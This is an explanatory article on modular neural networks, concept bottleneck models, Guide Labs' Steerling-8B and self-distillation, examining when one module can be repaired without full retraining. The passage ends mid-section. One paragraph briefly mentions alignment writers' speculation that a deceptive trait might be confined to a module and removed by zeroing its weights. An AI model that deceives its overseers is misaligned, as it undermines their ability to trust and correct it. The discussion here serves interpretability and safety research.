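# Modular neural networks with readable intermediate outputs, and repairing one part without full retraining

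## What a modular network is, and the argument for repairing one part

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the totals and passes the resulting list to the next layer. A large network has billions of weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. The lists that the layers produce are called activations, and they change with every input.

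Training is the search for weights that give good outputs. The network starts with random weights. A training program gives it an example, measures the gap between its output and the right answer, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that gap (backpropagation). The program then changes each weight slightly to narrow the gap and moves on to the next example. It usually goes through the data many times. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works, typically with less data and smaller changes. Sometimes engineers first freeze part of the network so that only the remaining weights change.

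Nobody decides which weights do what when a network is trained, so when the network makes a systematic mistake, its owner can see the mistake but has no obvious place to correct it. One remedy is full retraining, which means training all the weights again, from scratch or on the whole training set. This takes a lot of compute, and the new network may differ from the old one in ways nobody wanted. If a network is built from parts that pass each other inspectable outputs, local repair seems to offer a remedy that takes less compute. It means finding the part that went wrong, correcting it and leaving the rest fixed. The case for local repair depends heavily on what counts as a part.

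### What counts as a module

The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the field has no universally agreed definition of modularity, but that the definitions share the idea of something that can be broken down into sub-entities. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, also require the subsystems to be relatively independent, replicable and composable. For the purpose of repair, a module is a part of a network with its own weights and a defined input and output. The interface between two modules consists of the values that one passes to the next. An intermediate output is anything a module or layer produces before the final answer in a form that a person can inspect. A monolithic network is trained as a single piece, with no division into modules imposed on it.

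The word "defined" distinguishes a module from a layer. Any layer has its own weights and accepts and returns lists of a fixed length, but nothing states what the returned numbers ought to be, so nobody can call them wrong. In ordinary software, a specification provides that statement. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fixes That Fail* that machine-learned models rarely behave like software modules because they have no explicit specification.

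In architectural modularity, designers set the boundaries between modules before training, for instance by building two separate networks and connecting the output of one to the input of the other. In emergent modularity, a network that began as one piece develops groups of neurons during training. The neurons in each group connect densely to each other and sparsely to the rest of the network, and the groups may do distinct jobs. (A neuron is a single position in a layer and produces one number in that layer's list.) In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for interpreting the insides of networks, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) distinguish two forms of architectural modularity. "Hard" modularity uses separate branches, while a "softer" form leaves the modules connected but makes them compete for access to information. They also judge that methods for finding modules after training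 have had very limited success.

Parts of a network that are wired separately don't necessarily do separate jobs. The separation in wiring can be measured directly by comparing the number of connections inside groups with the number expected if the same connections were placed at random. It is harder to measure which part does which job. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) describes experiments that varied the structural modularity of a simple architecture. The modules separated by function only when their structural separation was extreme. A designer who builds two modules with many connections between them may therefore find that both are involved in every job.

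### Modular networks before deep learning

The idea is nearly as old as practical backpropagation, and its first purpose was to save computing time. In 1988 Alex Waibel wanted a network that would recognise the Japanese stop consonants. *Consonant Recognition by Modular Construction of Large Phonemic Time-Delay Neural Networks* describes one small network that distinguished B, D and G with 98.3% accuracy and another that distinguished P, T and K with 98.7%. A single network for all six sounds reached 98.3%, but training it took more than two weeks on a four-processor machine, so Waibel tried to join the two small networks.

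Each network worked almost perfectly on its own three consonants, but running both on every sound and taking the answer with the highest activation gave only 60.5% accuracy. Each had been trained on only its own three consonants, so its activations on the other three were meaningless. Waibel then froze the first layer of each network and retrained only the layers above, which took about a day and raised accuracy to 98.1%. Adding four free units to the frozen layer, which he called "connectionist glue", raised it to 98.4%, and a short round of fine-tuning with nothing frozen raised it to 98.6%. The whole incremental process took between a third and a half as long as training a monolithic network.

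Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton raised a different problem with the single network. When it has to perform different subtasks on different occasions, learning one interferes with what it has learned for another. Their 1991 paper, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, introduced the design now known as the mixture of experts. Several small "expert" networks receive the same input, and another network, the gate, determines how much each expert counts for that input.

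The mathematics of the paper contains an early diagnosis of why local changes fail to stay local. Write d for the desired output, oᵢ for the output of expert i and pᵢ for the share that the gate gives it. Earlier designs blended the experts and measured the error of the blend:

E = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

Under this formula each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave behind. Change the weights of one expert, and the right correction for all the others changes with it. The 1991 paper has the gate pick a single expert at random, with probabilities pᵢ, and takes the expected error:

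E = Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Now every expert has to produce the whole answer, and its target no longer depends on the weights of the other experts. The simulations used a logarithmic variant that adapts the best-fitting expert fastest. The experts are still partly coupled, because a change in one can lead the gate to reassign cases, but that change can no longer reverse the direction in which another expert should adjust its output. The first formula practically guarantees co-adaptation, in which one module adjusts to the errors and tendencies of another.

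The first gains were in speed. On a task with four vowels, mixtures and ordinary networks all classified 90% of the test cases correctly, but the mixtures needed about 1,100 passes through the data and the ordinary networks 2,200 to 2,400. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, tested ten vowels and also found a gain in accuracy. The mixture misclassified 15.1% of cases from speakers absent from the training data, compared with 23.3% for the single network, when the input was only the two main resonance frequencies of each vowel.

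The experts also divided the work in ways that made sense afterwards, though nobody had assigned their roles. In the ten-vowel task, one expert always handled the four vowels that speakers form at the front of the mouth. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan trained a mixture both to name an object and to locate it. The simplest expert always ended up with location, the easier job. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes that training will find sensible modules unaided, but the tasks were tiny and could be split in obvious ways.

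### Two digits and a sum

The argument for local repair usually assumes that modules work in sequence, each doing one step, unlike the experts in a mixture, which work in parallel and each give a complete answer. For example, a network might take images of two handwritten digits and output their sum. Its first module, the reader, turns each image into a digit, and its second, the adder, turns the two digits into a total.

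Suppose the reader gets 95% of digits right. If its errors on the two images are independent, it reads both correctly in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases, so nearly one sum in ten includes a misread digit. An engineer checks the intermediate outputs for the failures and finds that the reader mistakes 4s for 9s. If all ten digits are equally common and this is the only fault, the reader misreads half of all 4s. The engineer leaves the adder unchanged and retrains the reader with more examples of 4s until it gets 99% of digits right. It then reads both images correctly in 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of cases.

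A monolithic network, by contrast, maps two images of digits directly to their sum. If it outputs 12 when shown a 4 and a 3, it may have misread the 4 as a 9, misread the 3 as an 8, or read both digits correctly but added them incorrectly. The engineer can collect more failures and guess at the cause, but the network has no readable intermediate output that shows which error occurred.

The arithmetic is simplified in two minor ways. First, it assumes independent errors, but real errors are often correlated, since both digits may be in the same untidy handwriting. If the misreadings always coincided, the reader would get both digits right in 95% of cases rather than 90.25%, with the same accuracy per digit, and retraining would gain less. Second, a few sums are correct by accident, such as when the reader mistakes a 4 for a 9 and a 9 for a 4, so a correct sum does not prove that the digits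 were read correctly.

The assumption that the adder needs no change is a larger one. It holds if the adder is a fixed rule of arithmetic that receives one digit for each image. It may not hold if the adder is itself a trained network and the reader passes it ten scores per image, one for each possible digit. If the reader often mistook 4s for 9s, the adder may have learned that a high score for 9 with a middling score for 4 usually means 4. After the engineer fixes the reader, the adder will still apply this correction, and can then treat a real 9 as a 4.

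Retraining the adder as well may not be enough. Wu and colleagues define a "self-defeating improvement" as a case where improving one model makes a model that depends on it worse, even after the second model is retrained on the new inputs. They trace this to three sources of error. The first model may improve by a standard that does not serve the second. For example, an image model may get better at separating cats from dogs by making all dogs look alike, which leaves a later model unable to tell breeds apart. The second model may also be too simple to use the improvement, as when it can only separate classes with a straight line and the more accurate inputs arrange two classes so that no straight line separates them. Finally, the second model may have too few training examples to find the new best solution. Wu and colleagues also report such reversals in experiments with a realistic system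 that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images.

None of this can happen to an adder that receives plain digits, because a correct digit is always the best input. The example is therefore the most favorable case for repairing one part.

### The four claims

Someone who holds that engineers can repair a modular network locally is committed to four claims.

1. People can read the intermediate output correctly, which is to say that it means what its label says.
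2. They can trace a given fault to one module.
3. Changing that module leaves the network's other behaviour intact.
4. They can check the change for less than it costs to check the whole network again.

The digit network satisfies all four because its interface is a single digit, which leaves little room for misreading. An interface of ten scores would leave plenty, since the pattern of scores can carry information about the handwriting that isn't in the labels. Researchers call this leakage, and it occurs even in networks with a concept bottleneck, a layer whose units stand for concepts that people have named in advance.

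Tracing works because reading and adding are separate jobs that everybody understands. But Amer and Maul point out that the problems people give to neural networks are usually poorly understood, which makes them hard to divide into meaningful subproblems. A fault can also belong to a pair of modules rather than to either one alone. Wu and colleagues describe two models that feed a third and whose errors offset each other, so improving one of the two makes the third worse.

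An adder that receives two digits is easy to check because it has only 10 × 10 = 100 possible inputs. An engineer can test them all once, and after that a change to the reader requires new tests of the reader only. If the adder instead receives ten continuous scores per image, exhaustive testing is impossible, and the safe course is to retest the whole network. A narrow interface therefore helps with all four claims. It also discards everything about the images that a digit cannot express, including how uncertain the reader was, and the objections start with that loss.

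### Who makes the case, and who disputes it

The fullest version of the argument comes from software engineering. Hridesh Rajan's group, which works on splitting trained networks into one module per class, compares networks to programs in *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026). Large programs are easier to maintain when their parts have clear roles, and the group says modularity in a network "makes repair possible" because engineers can trace a faulty behaviour to a module and replace it. Most of the results the group lists are about reusing and exchanging modules, with repair as a further benefit. Amer and Maul say more cautiously that locating and fixing errors "tend to be easier" in modular systems.

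Engineers responsible for a product's safety have their own reasons to distrust a single network. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that claim. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, suggest removing modules as well as repairing them. If a dangerous trait such as deception were confined to an identifiable module, developers could remove it by setting that module's weights to zero. These writers present the idea as speculation. It requires emergent modules that match the traits people worry about, which is a lot to expect when training isn't designed to produce them.

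The classic argument for the opposing view comes from work on self-driving cars. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained one network to steer from camera images, using the human driver's steering angle as the only training signal. They never told it to look for lane markings. They argued that such a system will eventually perform better and be smaller, because its internal components adjust to serve the whole task instead of "human-selected intermediate criteria". People choose those criteria because they are easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee the best driving. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) describes a drawback of end-to-end training, which is that it leaves no clean break between the parts that extract features and the parts that control the car.

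Supporters and critics of modular design agree that it makes debugging easier. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that the company once built its driving software from separate modules because that made it "so much easier to debug", as Understanding AI reports in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla abandoned this design because codifying human values by hand proved too difficult. The two sides disagree about whether easier debugging is worth the performance lost by dividing the system into fixed modules.

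A designer can combine a rich learned interface with a readable one. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model whose components train together end to end and pass each other learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning. The model also produces structured outputs that people can read, such as objects and road elements. But an engineer who inspects these outputs will miss any information carried only in the embeddings.

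Waibel had faced the same trade-off in 1988. When he extended his method to all the Japanese consonants, the network scored 95.0% with its subnetworks frozen. Unfreezing them for a final round of training raised the score to 96.0%, removing a fifth of the remaining errors. But the subnetworks were then no longer exactly the ones he had trained and tested separately.

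## Experiments with intermediate outputs named in advance

The reader in the digit example passes digits to the adder because its designers chose that output. If they had trained the two together and checked only the final sums, the training would not have favoured digits over any other code carrying the same information.

### Why a correct answer does not fix the interface

Write the network as h(g(x)), where the module g turns the input x into interface values and the module h turns those values into an answer. Now take any invertible function T, meaning a function whose effect another function, T⁻¹, exactly undoes. Let g apply T to its output before passing it on, and let h apply T⁻¹ to whatever it receives:

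h(T⁻¹(T(g(x)))) = h(g(x))

The altered network gives the same answer as the original for every input, so a training program that measures only the answer scores the two equally, even though their interfaces may be completely different.

Suppose the interface holds two numbers, a and b, which are meant to be the two digits, and h adds them. Let T turn (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). For a 4 and a 3, the original network passes (4, 3) and outputs 7. The altered network passes (7, 1), and its second module, still labelled "adder", only returns the first number because the digit-reading module has already done the addition.

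Altering the interface makes the repair fail. If the reader mistakes the 4 for a 9, the original interface shows (9, 3), and an engineer who changes the 9 to a 4 gets the correct sum, 7. The altered interface shows (12, 6), and an engineer who still believes the first number is the first digit and sets it to 4 gets 4 instead of 7.

Training can easily produce such a network. If g ends and h begins with multiplication by weights, those weights can absorb this T without any change to the architecture. The starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, may favour one version over another, but for reasons unrelated to the names people give the intermediate outputs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point to related research on networks that perform equally well but work differently inside. Two networks with nearly identical accuracy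 can even yield contradictory explanations, with the same input feature counting for an answer in one and against it in the other.

The direct remedy is to give the interface a target of its own. Add to the training loss the squared distance between the interface values and the true digits, and for a 4 and a 3 the original network pays nothing, while the altered one pays (7 − 4)² + (1 − 3)² = 13. This requires somebody to label the digits in the training data, and it fixes the meaning only as far as those labels reach. (An exit head, a small classifier on an intermediate layer, avoids the extra labelling by using the labels of the final answer.)

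### Wiring without labels

An early hope was that the way modules were connected might teach each one its role, without labels for its intermediate output. In the neural module networks of Andreas and colleagues (2016), a program parses a question about a picture and uses the result to assemble a network. For "What colour is the dog?" it connects a module that finds dogs to a module that describes colours. The first produces a heat map over the picture, which people can inspect, and the second identifies the colour of the highlighted region. The modules train together on questions and answers, with no labels for the heat maps.

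Reusing modules in this way forces them to share one code, because a module that finds things has to work with every module that might come next. That code doesn't have to be the one people expect, since all the receiving modules can absorb the same T⁻¹. The heat map is a tighter constraint because it can only highlight places, though it can still highlight the wrong ones.

Subramanian and colleagues (2020) compared the intermediate outputs of such modules after training with what each module was supposed to return, using one set of tasks about pairs of images and another about paragraphs of text. The networks answered well, but their intermediate outputs differed from the intended ones, so a module's name alone was not evidence of what it did. Supervising the intermediate outputs directly and choosing the module design more carefully brought them much closer to the intended outputs, with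 little loss of accuracy.

### Concept bottlenecks

In the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues (2020), g predicts named concepts, such as the wing colour and beak shape of a bird, and h receives only those concepts. There are three ways to train g and h.

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, and h separately learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The two meet only when training is over.
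- In sequential training, g learns first. Engineers then freeze it and train h on its predictions, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both learn at once from a loss of the form (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts). As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary network with an ambiguous interface.

The choice of training method matters a good deal for repair. Sequential and joint training allow co-adaptation, but independent training rules it out because h never receives g's mistakes while it learns.

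*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of networks designed to be readable, reports that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends on the task. In tests by Koh and colleagues, the bottleneck reduced accuracy little or not at all in grading arthritis from knee X-rays, where doctors already reason from a short list of findings, but rather more in telling bird species apart.

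The bottleneck lets people correct intermediate outputs. If the network labels a bird's wings black and a birdwatcher can see that they are brown, the birdwatcher can override that one value and h computes a new answer. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy. This is good evidence that people can read the interface and that h uses it. It is weaker evidence for repair, because the correction leaves the weights unchanged and the network will make the same mistake on the next photograph unless someone retrains g.

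### Leakage

Concept bottlenecks usually pass on a score between 0 and 1 for each concept rather than a yes or no, so extra information can leak through the scores and spoil an intervention.

Two species may share every labelled concept, including black wings. A jointly trained g could still score "black wings" at 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other, both of which count as yes. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the lower score gives a loss of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 instead of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, a small increase that can be worthwhile if it lets h tell the two species apart. If the birdwatcher, who agrees that the wings are black, then sets the score to exactly 1, the answer may change even though the concept was already labelled correctly, because the override erases the difference in scores that h used to distinguish the species.

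Madsen and colleagues give the less contrived example of a unit labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. A reader could correctly calculate how much the unit affected an answer and still be misled by its label. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) reported that learned concept scores encode information beyond their concepts, and that the natural countermeasures do not fully remove it.

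One such countermeasure is to round every score to 0 or 1. This removes the fine gradations, but a pattern of errors across many concepts can still carry extra information, and rounding also discards real uncertainty. Independent training removes the pressure to encode extra information, since errors in the final answer never reach g. A third approach is to pass the extra information separately. Gao and colleagues describe hybrid designs in which h receives both the named concepts and a list of unlabelled values, so the concept scores don't need to carry anything else. However, h may then rely on the unlabelled values and make little use of the concepts. A language model called CB-LLM counters this with adversarial training that removes information about the concepts from the unlabelled values.

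Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. Gao and colleagues present this as a way to capture nuances that one number cannot. The extra numbers also make it harder to claim that the vector represents only the concept it is labelled with.

### One network for each concept

In all of these designs, a single g usually predicts every concept, so retraining g to fix one concept may change its predictions of the others. Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues avoid this in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* by training a separate image network for each concept. To classify German traffic signs, they use one module to detect a round shape, another for a red border and another for the digit 5, and a simple rule combines the results.

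Heidemann and colleagues take their reason from safety engineering. ISO PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for engineers to repeatedly collect data, design the system, evaluate it and look for the causes of its failures. With a single network, each round may require full retraining, and Heidemann and colleagues worry that improving the network on one safety goal may make it worse on another, so that the process never produces a network that meets them all.

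The team made their most instructive repair before training any modules, when they found a fault in their choice of concepts by reading a table of which concepts belong to each sign. They counted the differences between signs and found that the Yield sign, a white triangle with a red border, differed from most other triangular signs by only one concept, the symbol in the middle. If the network missed the symbol on a sign warning of ice, it would report Yield. Because the Yield triangle points down and the warning triangles point up, the team split "triangular" into two concepts, one for each direction, which raised the difference from one concept to three. They then flipped a small share of the true concept labels at random to simulate errors by the modules. With the split, accuracy on Yield fell much less as the errors increased, and accuracy on other signs hardly changed.

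They then improved four of the 44 modules by adding images from African, Arabic and Belgian datasets. A module needs only images labelled for its own concept, so it did not matter that these datasets contained different signs. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy rose for all four modules. The exclamation mark that signals general danger went from 91.05% to 95.52%, the only gain larger than the spread between runs. For one of the other symbols, the test set had only 60 positive examples. Accuracy on whole signs rose from 97.66% to 97.83%, which is about 7% fewer errors.

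This repair is fully local because it leaves 40 modules unchanged, but its effect is small. Heidemann and colleagues give no result for an ordinary network on the same data, so it is unknown how much performance the modular design loses. They also don't report whether results got worse for any individual sign. Leaving the other modules unchanged guarantees that the other concepts are unaffected, but the result for a sign that depends on a changed concept can still differ.

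Their comparison of rounded and unrounded scores measures the performance lost by using a narrow interface. With the simplest combining rule, which picks the sign whose list of concepts lies closest, unrounded scores gave 97.66% and rounded ones 96.01%. A decision tree did no better with unrounded scores. Each module was trained only on its own concept, so training on whole signs had not added extra information to the scores. The gain may well come from the scores expressing how uncertain each module was about its concept, which rounding would have removed along with any leakage.

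### A language model with named concepts

Unlike traffic signs, ordinary text does not have a few dozen obvious parts. The largest attempt to name concepts for it comes from the company Guide Labs, whose staff wrote *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

To create labels, the company had an existing language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts and trained a classifier to mark those concepts in some 11 billion passages. The concepts range from broad subjects to matters of tone. In a small study, people who saw only the words typical of a concept rated the machine-written names at 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. So the names make sense to readers, but one model still largely determines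 which concepts are marked in another model's training data.

For each position in the text, the layers of Steerling produce a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, h. An ordinary language model compares h directly with a list w(y) for every possible token y, and the better the match, the higher the token's score. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + e

The known part, k, is a sum over the named concepts. Each has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers, which the network multiplies by a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present. The unknown part, u, is built in the same way from 101,196 further concepts that have no labels and take shape during training. The residual, e, is whatever remains. Since the comparison with w(y) is linear, the score of a token splits too:

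score(y) = k·w(y) + u·w(y) + e·w(y)

Anyone can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score of each token. But the network computes e by subtracting k and u from h, so the three parts would add up to h even if k and u were random vectors. Whether the split is meaningful depends on the training, not on the exact sum.

Guide Labs used one loss to train the known scores to match the labels, another to train u to account for what k leaves out, and a third to penalise overlap between u and k. It also randomly switched off the residual, e, during training, a technique called dropout, at a rate of 0.1 in the main run and 0.3 in a shorter follow-up run. Because the network must sometimes predict without e, dropout discourages reliance on it and encourages the network to carry useful information elsewhere.

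The company also sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels during training, which independent training always does. To test the effect on a smaller model, the researchers took the tokens that each concept's vector favours most, and a judge model rated from 1 to 5 how well they matched the concept's name. The rating climbed to about 3.7 when the share of true labels never fell below half, but stalled near 2.6 when the share fell to zero. Performance on ordinary language tasks was the same in both cases even though the concepts' internal meanings differed, which is close to the T and T⁻¹ argument carried out in a real network.

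### How much of the prediction has a name

Madsen and colleagues measure concept contribution, the share of a token's score that does not come from the residual. They calculate this share from the absolute values of the score's three terms. It was 0.876 after the follow-up run and 0.893 after a last round of training to follow instructions.

Concept contribution counts unknown concepts as well as named ones, so the figure of nearly 90% doesn't mean that nearly 90% of the prediction passes through named concepts. If the known term were 1, the unknown term 8 and the residual 1, concept contribution would be 90% and the named share 10%. Guide Labs names some of the unknown concepts after training. *Interpretable Intelligence*, a company post by its chief executive, Adebayo, first published in 2024 and updated in 2026, lists British spelling and the word "you" across six languages among them.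 Those names are interpretations of what training produced, and the training did not constrain the concepts to match them.

Removing the residual would make the interface stricter, and Guide Labs tried this on the smaller model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, settled around 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The company kept the residual. Even the version without it had three times as many unknown concepts as known ones, so the loss of accuracy from running everything through named concepts must be at least as uncertain, and is probably larger.

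### The price as models grow

The paper's central claim is that this kind of readability does not reduce performance more as models get larger. Guide Labs trained a series of small models of two designs, each with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. In each series the loss fell roughly as a power of the compute. For left-to-right models the exponent was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For models of Steerling's type, which fill in masked tokens in blocks, it was −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it. The models with the module improved faster as compute increased, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module imposes a small fixed offset.

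They acknowledge that the module burdens small models far more than large ones. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the weights in a model of 10 million and about 4% in Steerling. This difference alone would make the improvement look steep. The slopes are good evidence against a penalty that grows sharply with model size, but they can't show that the remaining penalty is constant, let alone that it vanishes.

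Guide Labs compared the full-size Steerling with other developers' models, not with an otherwise identical model lacking the module. Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of about 58%. After instruction training, on a different set of benchmarks, Steerling scored 33.6% and five open models of similar size averaged about 45%. Differences in data and compute could explain much of either gap, so these figures don't isolate any loss in performance caused by the concepts. They do show that a network of this kind can work at 8 billion weights, which was not at all obvious beforehand.

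The claim that larger models become more readable also needs qualification. In the small models, all four of the company's measures of readability improved with compute. Steerling scored slightly below that trend on concept contribution (0.876 against a predicted 0.915) and on the match between concepts and names (3.77 against 3.87). Its overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 predicted by one way of fitting the trend but worse than the 0.62 predicted by another. Instruction training then raised the overlap to 2.86. Fine-tuning may therefore blur the separation established in earlier training, which would be a problem for repairing such a model by training it further.

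### Changing a concept by hand

If the concept labels are accurate, changing a concept should change the text in the corresponding way. Guide Labs tested this by steering, which adds a concept's vector to the hidden states in the later layers while the model generates text. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, a judge model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for how well the text read. The table reports the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is high only if both scores are high.

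| Condition | Concept present | Quality of text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Main run, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Follow-up run, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a written description did, but it damaged the prose. After the main run, about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, failed to activate at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such injections from the network's training. In the follow-up run, they injected concepts and trained the model to respond, which helped without hurting its other abilities. Training a network to produce a named value doesn't automatically train it to work properly when somebody changes that value. Even after the follow-up run,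 steering only about equalled what the earlier model achieved with a plain description in the prompt.

Suppressing a concept by subtracting its vector lowers the score of every token whose vector points the same way, but it also raises the score of every token whose vector points the opposite way. When the team subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the model began to favour unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They fixed this by lowering only the scores of tokens that the concept favours.

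Adebayo claims that suppressing the responsible concepts cut Steerling's harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. The figure is hard to assess because the post does not explain how the company chose the prompts, how it judged the outputs, or what else changed. Like the other results for Steerling, it comes from the developer, but the company has released the weights and code, so others can check it.

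Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so it works more like a standing override than a repair. Guide Labs' own model did need repair. Halfway through the main run, its scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, began to fall, and at the end it was poor at mathematics and code. The engineers compared the scores with the training schedule and data, and concluded that the likely causes were too much masking of the text and too little mathematics and code. They then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, an eighth as many as in the main run. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 46.4%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems from 14.0% to 44.4%. The concept module was of little use in this repair, because its names mostly describe what a passage is about rather than skills such as arithmetic.

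## Experiments with self-distillation

Self-distillation uses a network's last layer to supply training targets for the earlier layers, so it does not need the concept labels that concept bottlenecks and models like Steerling require. A person can then read a provisional answer at each depth, rather than the named concepts that a concept bottleneck would show.

Ordinary distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities given by another, already trained network, the teacher. If the teacher gives a photograph 80% for "cat", 15% for "lynx" and 5% for "van", the student can learn from this one example that a lynx is a more likely mistake than a van, which the label "cat" alone would not show. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised the technique in 2015, mainly as a way to make a small network perform nearly as well as a large one.

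### Training a network on its own last layer

In *Be Your Own Teacher*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) used the same network as both teacher and student. They divided ordinary image classifiers, such as the 50-layer ResNet50, by depth into sections, usually four. After every section except the last, they attached an exit head with a small compressing layer and a layer that gives a probability for each class. The network's normal output served as the deepest head. They trained all the sections and heads together.

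Each shallow head i has three targets: the correct label, the deepest head's probabilities and the deepest head's feature map, which is the grid of activations from which that head computes its answer. Its loss is

lossᵢ = (1 − α)·CE(qᵢ, y) + α·KL(qᵢ, q_C) + λ·‖Fᵢ − F_C‖²

Here y is the correct label, qᵢ and Fᵢ are the probabilities and feature map of head i, and q_C and F_C are those of the deepest head. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero only when they match. α and λ control how much the deepest head's probabilities and features count. Both are zero for the deepest head, so it learns from the labels alone.

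Take three classes, of which the first is correct. The shallow head gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the deepest head (0.8, 0.15, 0.05).

CE = −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.511

KL = 0.6·ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.105

With α at one half, these two terms contribute 0.5 × 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.105 ≈ 0.308 to the loss. (KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so swapping the two heads would change the KL term from 0.105 to 0.092.) Both terms push the shallow head towards the first class. But if the deepest head had wrongly put 0.8 on the second class, the KL term would push the shallow head towards that mistake while the cross-entropy still pushed it towards the first class. The shallow head is therefore trained partly to predict the right answer and partly to predict the network's final answer.

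Self-distillation changes the network, since the errors of every exit head flow back into the layers below it. But it does not give the network a readable interface, because each section receives the full activations of the previous one, not the exit head's answer. Overriding an exit head therefore changes nothing downstream, whereas a birdwatcher who overrides a value in a concept bottleneck changes the final prediction. Engineers can remove the heads after training without changing the final answers.

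### Accuracy at each exit

Zhang and colleagues report that adding the heads raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, by an average of 2.65 percentage points over the ordinary network. That figure is for all the heads combined. The deepest head alone gained about 2.0 points on average in their results.

Distillation accounts for little of the improvement. ResNet50 scored 77.68% after ordinary training, 80.27% with exit heads trained only on the labels, and 80.56% with self-distillation. In the four ResNets the paper compares this way, training the heads on labels alone produced 83% to 93% of the deepest head's improvement.

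*SCAN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same group in the same year, placed an attention module before each shallow head. This module is a small network that multiplies the section's activations by weights between 0 and 1, so that each head can select the activations it needs. The group added it because the heads seemed to interfere with each other. The third exit of ResNet50 had done worse in the shared network than when trained individually. The table gives the percentage of images that ResNet50 classified correctly at each exit.

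| Data and method | Ordinary training | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Deepest head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, self-distillation | 77.68 | 68.23 | 74.21 | 75.23 | 80.56 |
| CIFAR-100, with attention modules | 77.68 | 73.69 | 78.34 | 80.39 | 80.45 |
| ImageNet, self-distillation | 73.56 | 43.95 | 58.47 | 72.84 | 75.24 |
| ImageNet, with attention modules | 74.47 | 53.86 | 66.54 | 73.57 | 75.88 |

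These accuracies are now mainly of historical interest, but the two CIFAR-100 rows show that they are a poor guide to where a network does its work. In the first row, the third section appears to add about 1 point and the fourth more than 5. In the second, the third section appears to add 2 points and the fourth almost nothing, although the two networks have the same backbone and their final accuracies are within 0.11 points of each other. The better heads may read out information that was already there, or training with them may have moved work into earlier sections. The accuracies can't distinguish between these explanations.

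Exit heads are good at saving computation. In SCAN, the network stops at the first exit whose highest probability exceeds a set threshold. With thresholds chosen by automatic search, the networks ran 4.41 times faster on average on CIFAR-100, and 1.99 times faster on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), without losing accuracy.

### Reading a language model early

Language models allow a form of exit that needs no extra head. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for such models, adds an update to the hidden state:

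h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

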